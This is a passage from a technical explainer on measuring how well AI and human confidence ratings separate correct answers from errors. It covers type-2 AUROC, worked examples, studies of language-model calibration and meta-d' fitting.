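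*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) accounts for question difficulty directly. Across questions, activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty, but they still helped separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The within-question comparison is better evidence that a probe detects something about the answer, because both answers share the same difficulty. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain information about correctness, which the model may not use.

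The scores may also measure different things rather than a single underlying confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that four common confidence measures respond to different parts of the same conversational turn.

### Before, with or after the answer

A type-2 judgment is about a decision that the system has already made, so it matters when the researcher asks for the confidence rating. One prompt in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to rate how confident it is that it can solve a problem and then to solve it. In one condition, *LLM Microscope* (2025) requests a rating without any answer, and in another it requests the rating in a second turn, after the answer. The researcher can still compute an area under the ROC from ratings given before the answers, but these ratings are forecasts, which can draw only on the question and the model's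 general ability, not on the particular answer.

A model can also write its answer and its confidence in one reply. This needs only one call and puts the rating right after the answer, but the prompt then includes the request for a rating, which may change the answer. Asking for the rating in a separate call avoids this problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) first collects the answer, then shows the model the question and its answer in a new call and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. If the model reasons in writing before answering, the second call can include that reasoning.

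In the second call, the model rates text that could have come from any source. Kim and Kang tested how well such ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones by supplying the answers themselves. On average, the reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs it received less. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the right one.

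### The area by hand

Take a system that has answered 150 questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

| Rating | Correct answers (100) | Wrong answers (50) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |

To draw the type-2 ROC, we take each rating in turn as the lowest that counts as high confidence. If only a 4 counts, the type-2 hit rate is 40/100 and the type-2 false-alarm rate is 5/50. Lowering the threshold adds more correct and incorrect answers. *Facial mimicry and metacognitive judgments in emotion recognition* uses this method for human ratings on an 11-level scale.

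| Ratings that count as high | Type-2 hit rate (H) | Type-2 false-alarm rate (F) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Straight lines between these five points divide the area into four strips. The area of each strip is its width (the increase in F) times its average height (the average of the two values of H):

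AUROC2 = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.75

Studies of human metacognition sometimes write the calculation in another way, as *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks* does:

AUROC2 = ½ + ¼ × Σ [(next H − this F)² − (this H − next F)²]

The same four strips contribute 0.15, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.15 to the sum. The total is 1, so the area is again ½ + ¼, or 0.75.

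Counting pairs gives the same value. There are 100 × 50 = 5,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher rating in 3,250 of them, the two tie in 1,000, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 750. Counting each tie as a half gives 3,750/5,000 = 0.75.

If the system could report only "high" (for 4 and 3) or "low" (for 2 and 1), the curve would have a single point between its corners, at F = 0.30 and H = 0.70. The area for a two-level scale is (1 + H − F)/2, which here is 0.70. The answers are the same as before, but 1,100 pairs that the four-level scale ranked are now ties. It had ranked 800 of them correctly and 300 incorrectly, so merging the levels lowers the area.

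The loss depends on where the scale is cut. If only a 4 counted as high, or only a 1 as low, the area would be 0.65. A two-level AUROC2 therefore varies with how readily the system reports high confidence, which is the bias researchers want to keep out of the measure.

Offering more levels helps only if the system uses them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models that Dai and Wang tested used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values. Across the five scales they compared, confidence was on average most informative on the scale from 0 to 20 and least informative on the scale from 0 to 5. But their formula for meta-d' first splits the ratings into high and low at 90% or 95% of the scale. With the 90% cut, only 5 counts as high on the scale from 0 to 5, while both 19 and 20 count as high on the scale from 0 to 20. Some of the difference may therefore come from the position of the cut.

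### Too few errors

AUROC2 is the average, over all errors, of the share of correct answers that have higher confidence than the error, counting ties as half. A highly accurate system makes few errors, so this average has few terms. If a system makes 10 errors, AUROC2 is an average of 10 numbers, however many correct answers there are, and moving one error from the lowest confidence to the highest can lower it by 0.1.

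With 10 errors, 90 correct answers and an AUROC2 of 0.80, a standard approximation gives a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.09. It is near the bottom of this range if the errors all have similar confidence and near the top if their confidence varies widely. A 95% interval would extend at least 0.12 to each side. Adding 900 correct answers would reduce the standard error only to between 0.05 and 0.08, whereas quadrupling both counts, to 40 errors and 360 correct answers, would halve it. AUROC2 is undefined when there are no errors, because there are no pairs to compare.

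In the August 2026 pilot study *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal wrote 45 fictional case descriptions of patients with memory or thinking problems. Each model had to choose between Alzheimer-type disease and impairment caused by depression, give a confidence from 0 to 100, and indicate whether it needed more information. Each case appeared with three versions of the prompt, which made 135 trials per model. In 27 of these, the evidence deliberately favoured neither diagnosis, so only the other 108 had a right answer.

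The error counts below follow from the accuracies that Nazzal reports, and the standard errors come from the same approximation as above.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 108 trials | AUROC2 | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 | 0.04–0.08 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 | 0.05–0.09 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 | 0.09–0.14 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 | 0.06 |
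| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | Undefined | – |

Nazzal points out that gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than gpt-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC2. The two models made only four and six errors, so the difference of 0.087 could easily be due to chance. The low AUROC2 for gpt-5-nano is harder to attribute to chance, because that model made enough errors for a reasonable estimate.

Even these standard errors are too small, because they treat the 108 trials as independent when they are 36 cases with three prompts each. The main analysis of gpt-4.1-nano counts seven errors and gives an AUROC2 of 0.876. All seven errors fell in two groups of three cases each, and they came from at most five different cases. Five of them were in one group, whose cases had moderate evidence for Alzheimer's disease and some conflicting signs of depression. The model was right in 44% of that group's trials, with an average confidence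 of 73%.

Although gpt-5.5 made no errors, its confidence still varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence. This is useful to know, but it can't show whether the model's confidence would drop on a case it got wrong. Nazzal concludes that testing stronger models requires harder cases, close to the boundary between the two diagnoses.

### Missing ratings in a study of 33 models

A larger sample doesn't help if some of the ratings aren't real. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 language models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects. The full set had 1,500 questions, 250 from each of six subject groups. Cacioli put each question in a new conversation and asked for a letter from A to D, then a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Timeouts cut short the runs of 12 models.

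AUROC2 ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemma 3 1B answered 39% of the questions correctly, so its AUROC2 was computed using hundreds of errors and is good evidence that its stated confidence carried no information about correctness.

In the first version of the study, the program that read the replies filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it found no number. It did this for 980 of the 1,500 ratings from another model, GPT-oss-120B, which had left out its confidence in most of its replies. The study reported an AUROC2 of 0.530 for the model and treated it as a distinctive failure of monitoring. The second version excludes all the filled-in ratings, including five from other models, and 13 answers that the program could not read. This leaves GPT-oss-120B with 518 questions and an AUROC2 of 0.800.

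One can nearly reproduce the false result from the true one. About 65% of the ratings were filled in, and this share was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Both ratings are therefore 50 in about 43% of pairs, which tie. In 23% only the correct answer has a genuine rating, and in another 23% only the wrong answer does. If all the genuine ratings are above 50, the first group counts fully towards the area and the second not at all. The remaining 12% of pairs have two genuine ratings and an area of 0.80:

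0.43 × 0.5 + 0.23 × 1 + 0.23 × 0 + 0.12 × 0.80 ≈ 0.54

Excluding the invented ratings was right, but the 518 remaining questions are not a random sample, because the share of missing ratings varied from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall. The area for the full set could be higher or lower than the corrected value. Kim and Kang also dropped replies that they could not read. They lost the most, about 10%, on a dataset where one model's long answers often reached the length limit before it stated a probability.

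Cacioli also computed AUROC2 for each model in each subject group, but many of these 198 combinations had few errors. Half had 20 or fewer, 28 had fewer than ten, and 36% of the 95% intervals were wider than 0.25. Averaged over the models, confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied and professional subjects (0.750) and worst in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). This ordering of the best and worst groups was stable when Cacioli resampled the questions. However, when he split the questions into random halves, the median correlation between a model's AUROC2 scores across subject groups in one half and those in the other was only 0.16.

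Narrow intervals can also be misleading. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in natural science, AUROC2 was 0.485 with an interval from 0.470 to 0.497, probably because every error had the same top rating as nearly all of the correct answers. The interval is computed by resampling the observed answers, so if no observed error has a low rating, no resample will contain a low-rated error.

Having an answer and a rating for every question also makes it possible to see why a newer model scores higher. AUROC2 rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that the older one got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. On the rest, its confidence was less than 3 points lower than the older model's, so the improvement came mostly from making fewer confident errors. AUROC2 also rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5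 corrected only 35% of the older model's confident errors, but its confidence on the rest was about 8 points lower, which is an improvement in monitoring.

Twenty of the 33 models had also taken a different test, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. AUROC2 on that test did not correlate with AUROC2 on MMLU. The tests differed in both their questions and the type of rating, so the cause is unclear, but a good result with one kind of score does not guarantee a good result with another.

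### Does an energy score add anything to softmax?

A more elaborate score is worth computing only if it catches errors that a simple one misses. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* for predictive coding networks, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. The network's "energy" is the sum of these prediction errors and a penalty for a mismatch between the output and a target label.

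Unlike the probes above, an energy probe needs no training of its own. For each label, such as "cat" or "dog", it fixes the network's output to that label, lets the other layers' activity settle, and records the energy. The label with the lowest energy is the answer, and the gap to the second-lowest energy is the confidence score. This looks promising because the energy depends on every layer, whereas softmax uses only the last.

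Cacioli argues that the appearance is deceptive. In standard networks of this kind, the score is approximately

energy gap ≈ log-softmax gap + residual

The log-softmax gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two largest softmax probabilities, so softmax already provides it. The residual comes from the lower layers, and nothing in training makes it larger for correct answers than for wrong ones. The energy score should therefore behave like softmax with added noise. The argument requires that the activity hardly changes while it settles, and Cacioli's measurements support this, since the energy fell by only 0.08% over 13 steps. He presents the result as an approximation, not as a proof that an energy score can never do better.

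The first study trained each network once and tested it on 1,280 images from CIFAR-10. A pre-registered follow-up, *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026), trained ten networks of each type. It also included two types trained without cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

| Network | Softmax accuracy | Energy accuracy | Softmax AUROC2 | Energy AUROC2 |
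|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding, one network | 78.2% | 69.9% | 0.871 | 0.766 |
| Ordinary classifier with top-down layers added | 71.2% | 71.1% | 0.777 | 0.767 |
| Standard predictive coding, ten networks | 78.5% | 69.2% | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| Squared error in place of cross-entropy, ten networks | 79.0% | 71.1% | 0.836 | 0.799 |
| Bidirectional predictive coding, ten networks | 77.4% | 77.6% | 0.824 | 0.832 |

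Energy did worse than softmax in every condition of the first study. In the follow-up, it did better only for the bidirectional networks, by 0.008, though it did so for all ten of them.

Differences in accuracy may also help explain the large gaps. The energy probe picks its own answers, and its AUROC2 measures how well it detects errors in them. In the three rows with large gaps, the probe was 8 or 9 points less accurate than softmax. In the two rows where the accuracies match, the AUROC2 values differ by no more than 0.01. The two scores apply to different answers with different labels, so the comparison does not follow Kim and Kang's rule. A more direct test would apply both scores to the softmax answers and check whether together they separate right answers from wrong ones better than softmax alone.

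The follow-up also shows that softmax confidence depends on the scale of a network's raw scores. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax, never changes which label comes first, but it can change which image has the higher confidence. If one image has raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three labels and another has 1.7, 0 and −5, the gaps between their two largest probabilities are 0.68 and 0.69. After division by 15, the gaps are 0.045 and 0.042, so the order reverses. When Cacioli divided the standard networks' raw scores by about 15, which matched their size to that of the networks trained with squared error, the softmax AUROC2 fell from 0.841 to 0.789. He suggests that rescaled softmax may be a fairer baseline for new scores. But if the goal is to catch errors, a new score has to beat the best available version of softmax, which in this test was the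 unscaled one.

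## Why the type-2 area changes with accuracy and item difficulty

AUROC2 depends on both how well a system does the type-1 task and how well it monitors itself. Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that even an observer with perfect self-monitoring cannot know which guesses will be right, so AUROC2 falls as the share of guesses grows.

Suppose an observer of the moving dots either sees the direction clearly and is always right, or sees nothing and guesses, and is right half the time. The observer reports high confidence after seeing the direction and low confidence after guessing, which is the best anyone could do. If the observer guesses on 20 of 100 trials, 90 responses are correct, 80 with high confidence and 10 with low, and all 10 errors have low confidence. AUROC2 is then 80/90 + ½ × 10/90, or 0.94. If the observer guesses on 60 trials, 70 responses are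 correct, 40 of them with high confidence, and AUROC2 falls to 40/70 + ½ × 30/70, or 0.79, even though the observer's self-monitoring is just as good.

### The type-2 area of an ideal observer

The signal detection model gives an exact AUROC2 for an observer who monitors perfectly. Suppose leftward and rightward motion are equally frequent and both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1. The criterion lies midway between the curves, at 0, and confidence is the distance of the evidence x from the criterion. The curves are centred at −m and +m, where m = d'/2, and the observer's accuracy is Φ(m).

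Given x, the probability that the response is correct is 1/(1 + e^(−d'|x|)), which increases with the distance |x|. Ranking responses by distance therefore ranks them by their probability of being correct, and no other use of x could separate correct responses from errors better.

We can find the area by taking two rightward trials at random, with evidence x₁ and x₂. (Leftward trials give the same result by symmetry.) The sum x₁ + x₂ has a normal distribution with mean 2m and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(√2·m). This happens when both values are positive, which has probability Φ(m)², or when one is negative and the other is positive and further from 0. Either x₁ or x₂ can be the negative value, and these two cases are equally likely, so each has probability [Φ(√2·m) − Φ(m)²]/2.

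If x₂ is the negative value, the first response is correct, the second is wrong, and the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC2 is the probability of this case divided by the probability that the first response is correct and the second wrong, which is Φ(m)Φ(−m):

AUROC2 = [Φ(√2·m) − Φ(m)²] / [2Φ(m)Φ(−m)]

Every term on the right describes type-1 performance. Since √2·m equals d'/√2, the first term is the area under the type-1 ROC curve. Φ(m) is the accuracy and Φ(−m) is the error rate.

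| d' | Accuracy | Type-1 area | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 0.90 |

All three observers monitor themselves perfectly, and the differences in AUROC2 come entirely from the task. Someone who saw only the last column would probably conclude that the third observer had much better insight into their own errors than the first. Psychologists often avoid this mistake by adjusting the difficulty until everyone has about the same accuracy.

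Guggenmos found the same pattern in simulated observers who calculate the probability that they are correct but report it with random error. When he made the stimulus evidence clearer and kept the amount of reporting error constant, AUROC2 rose with d'.

### Easy and hard questions in one test

The formula assumes that all trials are equally difficult. Most machine-learning benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which can raise AUROC2 even when a system's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones among equally difficult items. Suppose a system answers 100 easy questions with a confidence of 0.99 each and 100 hard ones with a confidence of 0.60 each.

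| Questions | Confidence | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 99 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.60 | 60 | 40 |

Within each half, every answer has the same confidence, so AUROC2 is 0.5. The whole test has 159 × 41 = 6,519 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. In 3,960 of them, the correct answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the correct answer has the higher confidence. Another 2,499 pairs tie, and in the other 60 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. With ties counted as half, AUROC2 is 0.80, the same as for the ideal observer with d' = 2. The system is also perfectly calibrated, so its calibration error would not reveal the problem.

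The system's confidence contains useful information because it shows which questions are hard, but a teacher who had never seen the system's answers could provide the same information.

AUROC2 also depends on the proportions of easy and hard questions. The same system would have an AUROC2 of 0.88 if 90% of the questions were easy, and 0.58 if 10% were easy. With only easy questions or only hard ones, its AUROC2 would be 0.5.

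For any set of groups, such as topics or difficulty levels, the overall area is a weighted average of comparisons within and between groups:

AUROC2 = Σ (share of correct answers from group g) × (share of wrong answers from group h) × P(correct answer from g > wrong answer from h)

The sum runs over every pair of groups g and h, including each group paired with itself, and ties count half. Comparisons between groups can lower the area as well as raise it. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that is perfect within every group but not overall. For example, suppose a system gets half the questions right in each of two equally common topics. In history its confidence is 0.51 when right and 0.50 when wrong, and in chemistry it is 0.91 when right and 0.90 when wrong. AUROC2 is 1.0 for each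 topic but 0.75 for both together, because correct history answers have lower confidence than wrong chemistry answers.

As a result, one score can do better than another on every part of a benchmark and still do worse on the whole. Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals by comparing 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 answers that the language model Stable LM 2 12B gave to four question sets. In the half of the data they held back for confirmation, 239 pairs had one score that did better on all four sets. In 66 of these pairs, the other score did better overall for some mixture of the sets.

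Of the 62 reversals the team found in the first half of the data, only 13 appeared again in the second half under all three methods of marking answers as correct. All 66 reversals in the second half disappeared when the team put the scores on a common scale by replacing each score's values with ranks within each question set. This conversion also discards any information about which sets are harder. In the example of easy and hard questions, it would make every confidence value equal and lower AUROC2 from 0.80 to 0.5.

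Image classification gave more stable results. The team compared four confidence scores for a ResNet-50 network on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, at three severity levels. The network's error rate ranged from 25% for slight changes in brightness to 93% for severe impulse noise. When they grouped the corruptions into four families, one score won in every family in 15 comparisons, and all 15 winners kept their lead on held-out images for every possible mixture. When they treated the 15 kinds separately, 10 of 14 winners kept their lead, one lost it for at least one mixture, and three cases were unresolved.

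Averaging each group's AUROC2 would leave out the comparisons between groups. Movahhedrad and colleagues consider this appropriate when people will use the scores only to rank answers within a group. If one threshold will apply to all answers, the comparisons between groups also matter, so the relevant measure is the overall area for the mixture the system will face.

The kinds of error a system makes can matter as much as the kinds of question. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study a verifier, a separate component that scores a model's outputs, in cases where success requires two conditions. Suppose a model writes programs that must both run and give the right result, and the verifier only judges whether a program will run. Its AUROC for overall success is

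AUROC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

Here q is the share of failed programs that run but give the wrong result. A_own is the AUROC for separating successful programs from those that don't run, and A_cross is the AUROC for separating successful programs from those that run but give the wrong result. If the verifier's scores perfectly separate programs that run from those that don't, but carry no information about whether the result is right, A_own is 1 and A_cross is 0.5. The overall AUROC is then 0.90 when q is 0.2. If the model learns to write programs that nearly always run, q might rise to 0.9, and the overall AUROC would fall to 0.55 even though the verifier hasn't changed.

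In this example, the type-2 area falls as the model becomes more accurate, whereas the ideal observer's area rises. As the model improves, it stops making the errors that are easy to detect, and the remaining ones are harder.

### Whether AUROC2 can compare two models

Machine-learning researchers disagree about how this affects comparisons between models. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that failure-detection AUROCs cannot be directly compared between models. Each model gets different inputs right and wrong, so each model's confidence score is tested on a different classification problem. A higher AUROC may mean that the score is better or that the problem is easier.

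They consider the comparison valid for many OOD tests, because every model receives the same inputs and labels. They make an exception for adversarial inputs, because an attacker alters these to fool a particular model, so different models receive different images. Even when the labels are the same, however, OOD AUROC doesn't measure the detector alone, since it can also rise when the classifier becomes more accurate.

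A year earlier, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, had shown how misleading a comparison could be. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 images. They then imagined copies of the network that mislabeled some of the images it had classified correctly, always starting with those it was least confident about, and left all the confidence values unchanged.

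| Correct answers made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Area under risk–coverage curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.438% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.439% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.456% |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.605% |

Making the least confident correct answers wrong in a copy of a model raises AUROC2, because every new error has lower confidence than all the remaining correct answers. It also removes the badly ranked pairs in which an original error had higher confidence than one of the changed answers. Yet no such copy is more accurate than the original at any confidence threshold. Ding and colleagues conclude that comparing AUROCs is fair only when the underlying model is the same, and they recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve otherwise.

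Jaeger and colleagues warn of a similar effect when a method for producing confidence scores also changes the classifier's training. If the method makes the classifier less accurate, it may add easily detected failures and so raise the AUROC. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) repeats the warning and reports accuracy alongside AUROC.

In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) use their tests of 523 image classifiers trained on ImageNet to defend comparisons between models. Replying to Ding and colleagues, they argue that AUROC effectively "normalizes" differences in accuracy.

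Their first reply is that the altered networks are unrealistic, because a real network that changed its answer would almost certainly change its confidence too. This is a fair point about how often the problem will occur, but Ding and colleagues needed only one possible case to show that a higher AUROC2 doesn't guarantee a more useful system.

The second reply is that the altered network really is better at recognizing its errors. Galil and colleagues imagine making more and more low-confidence answers wrong until AUROC2 reaches 1. A confidence threshold can then accept every correct answer and reject every error, so they are right that metacognitive sensitivity has improved. However, the alteration only made correct answers below that threshold wrong. The original network gives the same answers above it, so its user could accept the same error-free set.

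Galil and colleagues also criticize the risk–coverage area because a model's overall accuracy can dominate it. In their tests, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a better area than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy, however many uncertain answers the user rejected. The transformer exceeded 95% whenever the user accepted fewer than half of its answers.

AUROC normalizes accuracy only for constant confidence and perfect ranking. A system that has the same confidence in every answer gets 0.5 whatever its accuracy, and one that ranks every correct answer above every error gets 1. Measures based on the risk–coverage curve do not fix both values. E-AURC, for example, subtracts the best area possible at a given accuracy, but Galil and colleagues show that among models with constant confidence, it still gives 0.318 to one with 20% accuracy and 0.178 to one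 with 80%. Between 0.5 and 1, AUROC also depends on accuracy, as the three ideal observers show.

### A correlation of 0.03 across 523 classifiers

The third reply is empirical. Among the 523 classifiers, AUROC2 ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.03. The model with the highest AUROC2 had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence that AUROC2 does not generally favour less accurate models in a large collection of real ones, despite the concern Ding's example might raise.

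The correlation is much less reassuring within families of similar models. The table lists some of the larger families. In distillation, a network learns to imitate another network's outputs.

| Family | Models | Rank correlation of AUROC2 with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, not distilled | 28 | −0.68 |
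| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 |

The correlations within families range from −0.96 for seven ResNeXt models to 1.0 for nine versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with text. Values this extreme can easily arise by chance in small families, but the ViT and XCiT results are based on about 30 models each. The overall correlation is close to zero partly because strong relationships in opposite directions cancel out, so it doesn't show that accuracy and AUROC2 are unrelated.

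The correlation does not conflict with the formula for the ideal observer either, because the formula assumes that metacognitive efficiency stays the same as d' changes. The 523 classifiers also differ in architecture and training, which can change how well their confidence reflects the available information. These differences could hide the effect of accuracy. Suppose three observers had accuracies of 69%, 84% and 93% and all had an AUROC2 of 0.66. Accuracy would not predict AUROC2, but only the first observer would be monitoring perfectly. The other two could have reached 0.80 and 0.90 with the same type-1 performance.

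It is unclear whether this happened with the ImageNet classifiers. Galil and colleagues did not measure efficiency, and the two-choice formula doesn't apply directly to a classifier with 1,000 labels. A change in the kinds of error could have the same effect. If the errors that more accurate classifiers avoid are mostly the easily detected ones, their remaining errors would be harder to detect, which would lower AUROC2 and could offset the benefit of higher accuracy.

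Ashukha and colleagues show that a difference in AUROC2 between two models need not come from their confidence scores. Each value still measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors on that test, and a user may want to know which model does this better. But the difference is not reliable evidence for a particular explanation, such as one model having better self-monitoring.

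Some of the comparisons by Galil and colleagues avoid this problem. They found that temperature scaling raised AUROC2 for most models. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so each model makes the same errors before and after, and any change in AUROC2 must come from the confidence scores. They also tested averaging over 30 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. For one version of the VGG11 network, this lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points but lowered AUROC2 from 0.862 to 0.839. The network may make different errors with averaging, but the difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the drop.

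Movahhedrad and colleagues don't settle the dispute, because they compare different scores for the same model's answers. They exclude comparisons between models because changing the model generally changes the labels, which is the same reason Ashukha and colleagues gave.

### Combining accuracy and ranking on purpose

Someone choosing a system to deploy may not care whether fewer undetected errors come from better answers or better confidence. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for this purpose, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). The ordinary curve shows the share of errors among accepted answers, while the generalized curve shows accepted errors as a share of all answers, including rejected ones. The area under the generalized curve is the average rate of undetected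 errors over all thresholds.

If a is the accuracy, the area works out as

AUGRC = a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC2) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term falls as correct answers more often receive higher confidence than errors. The second term depends only on accuracy and remains even when the ranking is perfect, because a user who accepts nearly every answer will accept some errors. In Ding's example, AUGRC is about 0.39% for the original network and 0.43% for the copy with 300 extra errors, so the original correctly gets the better score.

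Traub and colleagues prefer AUGRC to the ordinary risk–coverage area because the ordinary area gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. They compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five.

AUGRC cannot show which system monitors itself better, because it is designed to reward accuracy. The ideal observers with d' of 1, 2 and 3 all monitor themselves perfectly, but their AUGRC values are about 12%, 4% and 0.9%.

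## Fitting meta-d' to a two-choice task, and how far to trust the result

Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce a real observer's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the observer's actual d' gives the M-ratio, the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency. If the signal detection model is right, an M-ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information behind the decisions, and a lower ratio means some of that information was lost before the rating.

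### From a table of counts to the M-ratio

The fit starts from a count of trials for every combination of stimulus, choice and rating. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, gives an example with three confidence levels. For the moving dots, the counts would look like this:

| Motion shown | "Left", 3 | "Left", 2 | "Left", 1 | "Right", 1 | "Right", 2 | "Right", 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftward | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
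| Rightward | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 89 |

The observer answered "right" on 128 of 146 rightward trials and on 16 of 186 leftward ones. Without the ratings, the usual formulas give a d' of 2.52 and a criterion c of 0.10.

The next step is to predict the ratings within each choice. Suppose the observer gives a "right" response high confidence whenever the evidence exceeds a confidence criterion t, which lies above c. The model then predicts how often this happens:

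P(high | correct "right") = Φ(d'/2 − t) / Φ(d'/2 − c)

P(high | wrong "right") = Φ(−d'/2 − t) / Φ(−d'/2 − c)

In each fraction, the denominator is the area under one of the bell curves beyond c, and the numerator is the part of that area beyond t. "Left" responses have mirror-image formulas and their own confidence criteria. A three-level confidence scale needs two criteria on each side.

Maniscalco and Lau give each side its own criteria because an observer may be readier to report high confidence in one answer than in the other. Take an observer with d' = 2 and no type-1 bias whose confidence criteria are at −1 and 1. This observer is highly confident on 59% of correct responses and 14% of errors. If the criteria move to −1.5 and 0.76, the observer is still highly confident on 14% of errors but on only 54% of correct responses, which lowers AUROC2. The observer's evidence hasn't changed,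 and meta-d' is 2 in both cases. Coordinating the two criteria may, however, be part of good self-monitoring. Maniscalco and Lau accept that this is an open question and provide code for an alternative comparison that penalizes poor coordination.

To find meta-d', one replaces d' in the formulas with an unknown, m, and looks for the value that best reproduces the ratings. However, the same type-1 criterion, c, produces a stronger bias when the curves are closer together. With d' = 3 and c = 1, the rightward curve peaks at 1.5, above the criterion, and the observer answers "right" on 69% of rightward trials. If m is 1, the peak moves to 0.5, and an ideal observer with the criterion still at 1 would answer "right" on only 31% of rightward trials. Maniscalco and Lau therefore hold the relative criterion, c' = c/d', fixed. Here c' is 1/3, so the criterion moves to 0.33 and the ideal observer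 answers "right" on 57% of rightward trials.

The usual way to search for m is maximum likelihood. For any setting of m and the confidence criteria, the formulas give the probability of each rating once the stimulus and the choice are known. The computer then calculates

log-likelihood = Σ count × log(predicted probability)

over the twelve cells of the table. It looks for the setting with the highest total, provided that the criteria stay in the right order. The value of m in that setting is meta-d'.

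### A case with 1,000 trials

Suppose an observer with d' = 2 and no bias judges 1,000 clouds of dots and reports only high or low confidence. The observer gets 841 right and 159 wrong. Confidence is high on 488 of the correct responses (58%) and on 46 of the errors (29%), with the same percentages for "left" and "right". Because c is 0, the relative criterion is also 0, and fitting the model means solving two equations:

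Φ(m/2 − t) / Φ(m/2) = 0.58

Φ(−m/2 − t) / Φ(−m/2) = 0.29

We can solve them by trial and error. For each candidate m, we set t so that 58% of correct responses get high confidence, then calculate the share of errors that would also get it.

| Candidate m | Confidence criterion t | Errors with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.03 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 23% |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 29% |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 34% |
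| 0 | 0.55 | 58% |

The observed 29% corresponds to a meta-d' of about 1.2, so the M-ratio is about 0.6. An ideal observer with d' = 2 would have been highly confident on 21 of the 159 errors, instead of 46. This observer's decisions are 84% accurate, but its confidence ratings distinguish correct decisions from errors about as well as those of an ideal observer who is right 73% of the time.

Even 1,000 trials leave the M-ratio quite uncertain, because only 159 of them are errors. The 95% interval for the share of errors given high confidence runs from about 22% to 36%. If everything else were exact, the M-ratio could lie between 0.46 and 0.77.

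For the same ideal observer with d' = 2, AUROC2 is 0.80 on a continuous confidence scale but 0.72 with the two confidence levels used here, because two levels produce ties. Meta-d' is 2 on either scale, because the fit accounts for where the observer divided the evidence.

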